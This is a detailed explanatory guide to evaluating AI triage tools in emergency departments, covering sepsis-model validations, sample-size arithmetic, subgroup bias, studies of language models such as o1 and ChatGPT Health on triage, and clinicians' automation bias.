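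An overall calibration figure can't replace this check. At Mass General Brigham, predicted and observed risk differed by about 5 percentage points on average for the sepsis definition used to train the model. This was the best agreement among the three definitions tried, according to Dutta and colleagues. But only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis by that definition, and an average error of 5 points would make a cut-off of 0.5% meaningless. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

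### How many high-risk patients a test needs

A tool can reach 95% sensitivity in a test by luck. The table shows the range of true sensitivities compatible with that result, using a 95% confidence interval.

| High-risk patients in the test | Patients found | Plausible true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 83% to 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |
| 240 | 228 | 91% to 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 93% to 96% |

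Suppose the hospital will accept the tool only if the test shows that its sensitivity is above 90%, and the true figure is 95%. The number of high-risk patients it needs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)]² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 238

The square roots measure how much the measured sensitivity would vary by chance if the true sensitivity were 90% or 95%. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The hospital therefore needs about 240 high-risk patients. If 2% of arrivals are high-risk, finding that many takes 12,000 visits, or about three months in a department with 50,000 visits a year.

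It takes longer to show that the tool beats the nurses, because the nurses' sensitivity is uncertain too. If the tool and the nurses tend to miss the same patients, as in the earlier table, the hospital needs about 340 high-risk patients. If their errors are unrelated, it needs about 440. If the tool and the nurses were tested on different patients, the hospital would need nearly twice as many.

### Reviewing every miss

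The 12 high-risk patients with a low-risk label are few enough for doctors and nurses to read every record. For each one, they should ask whether anyone could have seen the danger at triage and whether the tool had the information that showed it. If a patient reported a sudden headache and the tool received only "headache", its inputs need to change. A patient who was new to the hospital may have had an empty record. If a patient looked well and deteriorated six hours later, no triage system might have caught it. A patient who went to intensive care after a fall on the ward wasn't undertriaged.

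Reviewers who know that a patient died tend to find warning signs in the record. The hospital can reduce this bias by mixing in records of patients who did well and hiding the outcomes until the reviewers have given their opinions.

The review also has to include patients who were sent home, because some of the worst triage errors involve patients who are never admitted. Hospitals can search for these cases with automatic triggers, such as a return visit that ends in admission. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025) applied three such triggers to 124,053 visits to an academic emergency department to look for diagnostic errors.

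| Trigger | Visits flagged | Share that involved an error |
|---|---|---|
| Return visit leading to admission within 10 days | 4,159 | 5.2% |
| Move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,415 | 8.2% |
| Death within 24 hours of admission | 217 | 6.5% |

Reviewers would therefore read between 12 and 19 flagged records to find one error. A diagnostic error isn't the same as undertriage, but the low yield suggests that triggers are useful for choosing which records to read, though not reliable for counting mistakes. Triggers also miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home.

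### What happened when other hospitals tested the Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. An external validation tests a model on patients from a place or period it wasn't trained on. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

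Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

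Results at other hospitals were no more consistent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, in which the model did worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

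The Mass General Brigham data suggest why. The newer version of the model had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.95 among patients at ESI level 4 and 0.74 among those at level 1. A septic patient is easier to tell from someone with a sprained ankle than from another very ill patient. A hospital that sees many minor injuries will therefore report a higher AUC than a cancer centre, even if the model is equally good at separating the patients who are hard to tell apart.

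The definition of the outcome affects a tool's measured accuracy as much as the choice of patients does. Dutta and colleagues calculated three AUCs for the same scores on the same visits: 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance.

### Is the newer version better?

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. They set the cut-off at each system so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

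| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no score was available in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 outperformed the original model at all four, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The Mass General Brigham test was silent, but in this one staff received alerts from version 2 while the original ran in the background. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so the alerts probably didn't distort the comparison much.

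TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis of 22 external validations in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, which is a fair objection given the improvement in version 2. The analysts' advice to validate locally still applies, because the version 2 score needed to find 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. Michigan would miss more than 40% of its cases if it used Emory's cut-off, even though both trained the same product locally.

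The results are less encouraging for triage than the AUCs suggest. Epic recommends ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis before a usable score existed. If those patients count as missed, the model found only 42% to 54% of all cases. Staff may have recognized many of the excluded cases without the model, but triage takes place in that first hour.

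The model also scored each patient many times. At Michigan, the median patient received 93 scores, and a single high score before sepsis began counted as a success. Only 25% to 44% of the scores the model gave in the four hours before sepsis were above its cut-off. A triage tool usually scores each patient once, so a hospital shouldn't accept a sensitivity that a vendor calculated over a whole stay.

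### Which patients nurses miss

Two studies describe patients who were first triaged at too low a level. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* covers 205,488 records from Bergen, ending in 2017, and 304,997 from Trondheim, ending in 2022. The Norwegian researchers counted patients as undertriaged if they were at level 3, 4 or 5 and died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. They found 1,579 such patients in Bergen (0.8% of records) and 736 in Trondheim (0.2%).

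The researchers then trained models to identify what distinguished the undertriaged patients from other severely ill ones. The strongest factor at both hospitals was the department the patient was referred to, and orthopaedic patients were at higher risk of undertriage. In Trondheim, patients who arrived late at night were also at higher risk. The orthopaedic result may partly reflect the study's definition of severe illness, which included going straight to an operating theatre. As the researchers acknowledge, someone with a broken ankle can need prompt surgery without being in danger.

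The data included no vital signs or symptoms, so the study can't show what the nurses overlooked. The Trondheim model was also weak, with an AUC of about 0.6. A more basic problem is that the abstract lists 24% of Bergen patients as high priority, while the results table lists the same 24% as low priority. Undertriage depends on which levels count as low, so the rates need checking before a hospital uses them as a benchmark.

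The second study, *Beyond Vital Signs* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2026), followed 10,792 adults whom nurses at two Korean hospitals first rated level 4 or 5 in 2025. Staff later raised 941 of them (8.7%) to a more urgent level. Those patients were older, with a median age of 61 compared with 56, and more of them had come by ambulance or from another hospital. They had also waited longer to seek help after their symptoms began, typically nine hours compared with about five.

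Their vital signs hardly differed from the others'. The median heart rate was 84 in both groups. A standard warning score based on vital signs had an AUC of only 0.58, as expected, since nurses had placed these patients at level 4 or 5 partly because their readings looked normal. A tool that relies heavily on vital signs will tend to overlook the same patients the nurses did.

Cha and colleagues trained a model on 43 pieces of triage information, including pain, the time since symptoms began and the type of complaint. Its AUC was 0.72. They propose using it to select patients for a second look.

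| Cut-off | Patients flagged for a second look | Raised patients found |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 85.5% | 94.2% |
| 5% | 53.3% | 79.4% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 57.1% |

To find 94% of the raised patients, nurses would have to recheck almost everyone. At the researchers' preferred cut-off of 5%, nurses would recheck half the patients, and the model would still miss 39 of the 189 raised patients in the test group.

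It is also unclear how many of the patients whose triage level staff raised were in danger. Of these 941 patients, staff moved 94% to level 3 and only 55 to level 1 or 2, the two most urgent levels. At that rate, the test group would have contained about 11 such patients, far too few to measure sensitivity for them. Patients who deteriorated after a correct initial decision also counted as undertriaged, and seriously ill patients whom nobody reassessed counted as correctly triaged.

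Nurses hadn't recorded oxygen saturation for 80.3% of the patients, and the researchers filled the gaps with a healthy 98%. Changing how they filled the gaps had little effect on the AUC, but a patient with low oxygen whom nobody measured would still appear healthy on that measure. The merged data also didn't identify each patient's hospital, so the researchers couldn't train the model on one hospital's patients and test it on the other's.

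### When the average hides a group

A tool can pass every test so far and still fail one group of patients. In this invented example, 40 of the 400 high-risk patients need an interpreter.

| | High-risk patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 360 | 352 | 8 | 98% |
| Interpreter needed | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% |

The tool identifies 95% of high-risk patients overall, but patients who need an interpreter make up a tenth of the high-risk patients and more than half of those it misses. A group of 40 patients is too small to distinguish a detection rate of 95% from 90%, but it is large enough to show a gap of this size, because the plausible range for these patients is 55% to 82%.

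Incomplete records may cause such a gap. If the nurse and the patient don't share a language, the nurse may write down fewer symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, and a model that treats anything unrecorded as absent will estimate a lower risk. An interpreter at triage would help these patients more than a new algorithm.

Past triage decisions can also bias a tool. According to *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), earlier research links lower priority in US emergency departments to being Black or Hispanic, preferring Spanish and having Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A model trained to predict the triage level a nurse would assign will learn any bias behind that pattern, and training it to predict something else may not remove the bias. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric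 patients* (2025) explains that biased triage levels and test orders can also affect a tool that predicts admission.

The choice of outcome can even hide the tool's errors. Suppose 40 high-risk patients needed an interpreter, and doctors admitted 30 of them and wrongly sent the other ten home. The tool identified 27 of the 30 and one of the ten as high risk, so its true sensitivity was 28 out of 40, or 70%. A hospital that uses admission to define high risk will count only the 30 admitted patients and calculate a sensitivity of 27 out of 30, or 90%.

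Sepsis studies have the same weakness, since the usual research definition counts only patients for whom staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the AUC leaves out more of that group's cases. The AUC at Mass General Brigham under this definition, 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, therefore doesn't show that the model misses sepsis less often in Black patients.

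The Korean data contain a possible example. Staff raised the triage level of 6.6% of patients on medical aid, a type of insurance the researchers used as a sign of poverty, compared with 8.8% of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also be that nurses triaged poorer patients more accurately or that staff were less likely to reassess them. In either case, the model could have learned to treat poverty as a sign of lower risk, because insurance was one of its inputs.

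Removing insurance from the inputs may not solve this, for the same reason that deleting asthma didn't repair the pneumonia model. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) notes that previous emergency visits, access to a family doctor and unstable housing can also predict patients' outcomes while reflecting unequal treatment. A hospital should instead report undertriage and overtriage separately for each group and include outcomes that depend less on a doctor's decision, such as early deaths and emergency returns. If the predicted risks are too low for one group, the developer should correct them before anyone considers a separate cut-off.

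Small groups take a long time to test. A department would again need about 240 high-risk patients who need an interpreter to show that the tool's sensitivity for that group is above 90%. If these patients make up a tenth of all high-risk patients, a department with 50,000 visits a year would take more than two years to see that many. It could pool its results with other hospitals that use the same tool, if they all define the outcome the same way and still report their own figures. Until then, reading the records of the patients the tool missed is the quickest way to notice that they have something in common.

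## Judging a language model as a triage tool

The tools described so far estimate risk from a fixed list of inputs. A language model reads free text, so it can use details in the nurse's note that those tools would miss, such as a headache that started suddenly.

### How it differs from a risk model

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A hospital can use the model without training it. Staff write a prompt, which describes the triage scale and includes instructions for assigning a level, and software adds each patient's note. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models also handled missing data and changes in the mix of patients better than conventional machine learning did. That could help patients with empty records. The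 hospital still has to test the model on its own patients, because the model can be wrong about them even if it needs no local training.

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same note can produce level 2 on one occasion and level 3 on another, whereas a risk model always gives the same estimate for the same inputs. Rewording the note or the prompt can also change the answer, even if the medical facts stay the same. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) cites earlier studies in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from a kappa of 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

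A hospital could ask the model about each patient three times and use the most urgent answer. If a high-risk patient gets a low-risk label in 20% of runs, the chance of getting it all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But a patient who can safely wait, and who gets a higher-risk label in 10% of runs, would then be given one 27% of the time. Repetition also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run.

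Language models don't give a calibrated probability by default. A model will write "90% confident" if the prompt asks for a number, but such answers may not be right 90% of the time. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each triage decision. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots undertriaged. A nurse who double-checked only the answers rated below "high" would have caught none of those 23 errors.

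The hospital can work out the missing probabilities by running the model on past visits and counting how many patients at each suggested triage level turned out to be high-risk. In this invented example, it uses 10,000 of its own past visits.

| Level suggested by the language model | Patients | High-risk patients | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 44 | 0.9% |
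| 4 or 5 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |

With a cut-off of 0.5%, the hospital can label patients at levels 4 and 5 as low-risk, but not those at level 3. But it has only three risks to choose between. Some level 3 patients may have a risk of 0.1% and others 5%, and no cut-off will separate them unless the model gives a finer grade. The hospital also has to redo the table whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone edits the prompt.

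### Diagnosis in a Boston emergency department

The most widely reported test of a language model on emergency patients is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), published in Science in April 2026. It compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two senior doctors in internal medicine, using the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

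The models and the doctors received the same text from the record at three stages. At triage, the text contained little more than the patient's age and sex, the complaint, the nurse's note and the first vital signs. The later stages added the emergency doctor's assessment and then the notes from admission. At each stage, each model and doctor listed up to five possible diagnoses.

Two other internists graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. They used the Bond scale, on which 0 means the list has nothing close to the true diagnosis and 5 means it contains the exact diagnosis. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

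| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 patients and the two doctors for 42 and 38. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the difference, because the graders almost never guessed which lists came from a model. However, they agreed on the quality score for only 54% of the lists. The cases were also the hospital's own records rather than tidy exam cases. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that this was his main conclusion, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

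The study included no emergency doctors, as Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), although some headlines reported that o1 had beaten them. It used internists, who she says rarely have to assess a patient from a triage note. She notes that o1 had a clear advantage at the two stages emergency doctors normally handle, but none at admission, where internists take over. That fits her explanation, but the gap might also have narrowed because fuller records make diagnosis easier for everyone. The study also had only two doctors, too few to represent a profession.

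Panthagani's other objection, which matters more for triage, is that the score rewards naming the final diagnosis, whereas emergency doctors look first for whatever could kill the patient, even when it isn't the most likely cause. Suppose a man's chest pain turns out to be acid reflux. A doctor who lists a heart attack, a torn aorta, a clot in the lung, a collapsed lung and a ruptured oesophagus, but not reflux, gets a poor score, even though the man needs those conditions ruled out. A list that includes reflux scores 5 even if it omits the heart attack. She would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions.

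A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to that. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, the triage information from 18 teaching cases for which doctors had agreed on the diagnoses nobody should miss. The model's lists included a median of 92% of those diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the results for GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. The paper doesn't show that the model's clearest advantage, naming the eventual diagnosis, extends to naming the dangerous ones.

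Doctors went on to admit all 76 Boston patients, so the experiment does not show whether o1 can recognize who can safely wait or go home.

Brodeur and colleagues describe their emergency experiment more cautiously than the headlines did, calling it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that decisions in an emergency department often concern triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, rather than diagnostic accuracy. They also note that the model had only text, while clinicians can see and hear how distressed someone is. An early version of the paper had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models had replaced it before the paper appeared. The researchers expect the newer models to do at least as well but didn't test them on these patients.

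### Which patient should go first?

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested whether GPT-4 could identify the more urgent of two patients from their clinical notes. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) reports that they used 10,000 pairs of past visits in which the patients had different ESI levels, spread evenly over the ten possible combinations. Wicklund's *Can AI Be Used to Triage ED Patients?* reports that GPT-4 chose correctly in 89% of pairs. In a subset of 500 pairs, GPT-4 was correct in 88% and a physician in 86%, a difference of about ten pairs.

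The even spread makes the task easier than real triage. Six of the ten combinations are at least two levels apart, such as 1 and 4. If GPT-4 got all of those right, it needed only 72.5% accuracy on neighbouring levels, such as 2 and 3, to reach 89% overall. Real departments have far more patients near the middle of the scale. The study also left out pairs at the same level, where a nurse might most want help.

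*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with paired studies of this kind: clinicians wrote the notes after triage, when they knew more than the triage nurse did. The result also gives no undertriage rate, because GPT-4 only chose between two people. The later studies described here used newer models but tested them on different patients and questions.

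In a much larger study, researchers at a university hospital in Thessaloniki compared seven language models with the doctors who had triaged 39,375 cases, according to the Greek outlet Protothema's *Μπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να κάνει διαλογή ασθενών στα Επείγοντα;* ("Can artificial intelligence triage emergency patients?"). A sample of that size should contain hundreds of seriously ill patients, enough to measure undertriage well. But the article doesn't give the model versions or their undertriage rates. The researchers also used the doctors' decisions as the standard, including their mistakes.

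Wong and Wong, two emergency doctors in Hong Kong, report undertriage separately. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to Princess Margaret Hospital in 2023, first with a prompt alone and then with retrieval. For each patient, a program searched Hong Kong's triage guidelines and 3,000 visits from 2024 for the closest matches and added them to the prompt. Retrieval adds local information without retraining the model. Experienced triage nurses who didn't know the original decision set the correct category for each patient, from 1 (critical) to 5 (non-urgent).

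| | Prompt only | With guidelines and past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement with the expert nurses | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Overtriage | 68 of 236 (28.8%) | 30 of 236 (12.7%) |
| Undertriage | 4 of 236 (1.7%) | 3 of 236 (1.3%) |

The extra material raised agreement by 26 percentage points but prevented only one undertriage. Nearly all of the improvement came from patients the model had previously rated too urgent. Correcting those ratings is useful in a crowded department, but a buyer who saw only the first row would probably think the tool had become much safer. The undertriage rates also look somewhat better than they should because the researchers grouped categories 1 and 2 together, so a critical patient placed in category 2 doesn't count as an error.

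Weighted kappa, the study's other main measure, has the same limitation. It penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but it penalizes placing a category 2 patient in category 4 as much as the reverse. It rose from 0.801 to 0.902, slightly above the 0.887 between the expert nurses.

Wong and Wong also looked at what happened to 226 of the patients, 130 of whom were high-risk by their outcome-based definition. The version with retrieval identified 124 of the 130 (95.4%), and the nurses who originally triaged them identified 117 (90.0%), with about the same rate of false alarms. This is the best result for a language model in these studies because it doesn't depend on agreement with anyone's triage decision. But the definition classed 58% of patients as high-risk, including many who were in no immediate danger. With only 130 such patients, the model's true sensitivity could be between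 about 90% and 98%.

Retrieval can also repeat nurses' habitual errors, because the past cases are labelled with the categories that nurses assigned at the time. In a small pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, which the doctors chose mainly for its cost and ease of access. The main study did not test any newer models.

### One added detail

A language model given the whole note also receives details that shouldn't affect a patient's priority. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas measured the effect of such details in a 2026 paper in npj Digital Medicine. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess who had looked about equally ill on arrival, and asked three open-source models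 which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. They asked first with only neutral clinical information, then again with one detail added. With only the neutral information, all three models did well above chance.

They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports these effects:

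| Change to the record | Effect on the patient who later deteriorated |
|---|---|
| Described as a frequent visitor | Lost first place in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
| History of psychiatric emergencies | Lost first place in up to 9.5% |
| Stigmatizing wording instead of neutral wording | Harmful changes 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more common |
| Race, language or insurance | No consistent harmful change |

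The frequent-visitor label did harm with all three models and at both hospitals, but the size of the effects varied a lot by model. The "up to" figures are the worst results, so other models were less affected. UT Southwestern describes the three only as open-source models and doesn't report which effects came from which model. A hospital therefore can't look up the results for its own model, and it can't assume that a commercial or newer one would behave the same way.

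The wording result is hard to interpret because at least one pair of descriptions differed in medical facts as well as tone. The neutral phrase was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", while the stigmatizing one described active heroin injection with the last use that day. Someone who injected heroin a few hours ago is at risk of an overdose or a serious infection, so a careful nurse might well give that patient a higher priority. If a model gives the patient a lower priority instead, that error is arguably worse than sensitivity to tone, but the example doesn't test wording alone.

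According to Alexander, the researchers added the detail to the patient who later got worse. Any detail that lowers a model's estimate of risk will look harmful in such a test, even if it indicates lower risk in most patients. A hospital that repeats the test should also add the detail to the other patient, to see how often it improves the model's choice. It should also run each unchanged pair twice, because a model that answers partly at random will switch some of its choices anyway.

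Jarrett and colleagues' finding about race conflicts with other work. Lee and colleagues found biases by sex and race in language models used for triage. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) paired positive and negative versions of 32 patient characteristics and also found discriminatory effects. Jarrett and colleagues judged the models by which patient deteriorated, a better standard than agreement with past triage levels. But they tested only three models at two academic hospitals, so their result doesn't rule out racial bias in another tool.

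Removing past visits and psychiatric history from what the model reads, the obvious remedy, would discard useful information, since a patient's fourth visit in a week with the same pain may mean that doctors have missed something. The hospital could instead run the model with and without these details and ask a nurse to reassess the patient whenever the suggested level changes.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

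OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, in January 2026. The following month, a team at Mount Sinai in New York reported that the service undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies (Ashwin Ramaswamy et al., *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The team tested it on 9–11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. The details are in the paper's supplement.

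The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark meant to sway the judgement. The service had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). The 51.6% comes from 64 answers about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The supplement also covers four emergencies with more obvious signs.

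| Emergency | Undertriaged, with test or examination results | Undertriaged, with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, the service undertriaged 33 of 192 times, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often it fails real patients, because the researchers chose the illnesses and repeated each description 16 times. Which emergencies the service missed is more informative than the average. It recognized those with unmistakable signs but often missed an asthma attack that was still getting worse.

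In the more detailed description, the asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's pulse of 102 and breathing rate of 22 both exceed the ESI limits that prompt a nurse to consider level 2. A raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood suggested that the lungs were beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often with the explanation that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Such a fluent explanation could also persuade a hurried nurse.

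Extra information sometimes changed the service's safety warnings for no good reason. When one patient described suicidal thoughts and a method, a crisis message appeared in all 16 conversations, but in none after the researchers added test results and vital signs. In another suicidal scenario, the same kind of addition increased the number of conversations with the message from 7 of 16 to all 16. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said the alerts appeared more reliably for lower-risk cases, according to *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* in Becker's Hospital Review.

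Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the error rate depends on how researchers pose the question. People don't normally forbid a chatbot to ask questions or make it choose a lettered option. Fraile Navarro's team tested the effect of format by writing their own asthma case and changing only how the model had to answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 lettered answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free-text answers and none of the lettered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care every time in both formats.

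The pattern reversed when the researchers tested six models on the Mount Sinai team's own cases. The models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four descriptions behind the 51.6% figure, they undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% when answering a patient-style message in free text. When the same message required them to give a letter, they undertriaged 21% of the time. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage advised same-day care, which the scoring treated as less urgent than going to the emergency department now.

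So the 51.6% doesn't hold for all language models, but the newer ones still have the problem. With the original prompt, they undertriaged the asthma patient described by symptoms alone in 8 of 12 answers and made no other errors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show whether OpenAI has since improved it.

The objection to making the model answer with a letter matters less for a hospital. A triage tool has to produce a level, so the forced choice in the consumer test resembles how a hospital would use the model. If a model explains that a patient needs emergency care but picks level 3, the patient will be queued at level 3. The hospital should test the exact format its nurses will see and check whether the explanation and the level agree.

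The consumer study doesn't give an undertriage rate for hospital tools. Its participants were deciding whether to seek care at all, and the chatbot had no examination findings. In an emergency department, a nurse takes the vital signs and can overrule the tool's suggestion. The study is still useful for choosing cases for a hospital's test set. A vendor's good results on strokes and severe allergic reactions are weak evidence of how well its tool handles early asthma attacks or ketoacidosis, so the test set should include enough of these cases to report their results separately.

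Consumer chatbots can affect even a hospital that never buys a language model, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice to wait a day may arrive sicker. Ramaswamy told Fox News, in *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*, that no independent body evaluates these products before they reach the public. Users of ChatGPT Health also can't choose which model answers them. A hospital has more control if its contract fixes the model version and requires notice of any change, so that staff have time to repeat the tests before using a new version with patients.

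## Deciding whose judgement stands when the tool and the clinician disagree

A silent test measures how often the tool and the nurses disagree, but nobody has to act on a disagreement until the tool goes live. The tool will then label some patients low-risk whom the nurse considers urgent, and the reverse. The formal rule for whose judgement stands is usually simple. With TriageGO, for example, the nurse assigns the triage level and can reject the tool's recommendation. But nurses may rarely reject it, or they may stop looking at the tool. In either case, the silent test is a poor guide to what will happen to patients.

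### How a label can displace a nurse's judgement

Suppose a 54-year-old man comes in with back pain that began an hour ago. His vital signs are normal, but he is pale and can't keep still. The nurse suspects a torn aorta and would give him level 2. The tool has only his age, the words "back pain" and the normal readings. It suggests level 4 with a low-risk label, which no rule requires the nurse to accept.

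One reason she might is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first figure one sees. A nurse who starts from 4 may settle on 3, which feels like a compromise but leaves the man in the ordinary queue.

The label can also change what the nurse looks for. If it appears before she has finished her questions, she may not ask whether the pain came on suddenly. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence against it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that this bias can lead clinicians to disregard contrary findings and even reverse correct decisions they have already made. The review reports particular concern about time pressure and heavy workloads, both of which are present at a crowded triage desk.

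A tool can influence a clinician's judgement without displaying anything. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with computer prompts. When an image was ambiguous, some took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. A triage tool that only warns about high-risk patients therefore implicitly labels everyone else low-risk.

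Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing, because the nurse accepts a level with one click but may have to type a reason to reject it. If that takes 30 seconds and she disagrees 20 times in a shift, she spends ten minutes on it while the queue grows. Her reason may also look weak on the screen. "Looks unwell" is vague next to a list of measurements, although it may be the most important fact about the man with back pain.

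Junior staff may find it hardest to disagree with the tool. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI that is wrong but appears confident. One consultant surgeon said that there are usually signs when a junior doctor makes an error, such as an incomplete history or an uncertain voice, but that the doctor may not feel able to question a machine that appears confident.

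*Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for a trial described below, lists fatigue, the habit of leaving the thinking to the computer, and diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias. When responsibility is diffused, the nurse may assume that the developers have made sure the label is safe, while the developers assume that the nurse will catch its errors.

Managers can unintentionally add to the pressure on staff to agree with the tool. They have good reason to check whether staff use a tool the hospital has paid for, and the rate of agreement is easy to measure. But once that rate becomes a measure of performance, a nurse who correctly overrules the tool appears to perform worse than one who gets a perfect score by accepting every label, including those for patients the tool missed.

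### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Several researchers have measured automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues found the largest effect, in an experiment that the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

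| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
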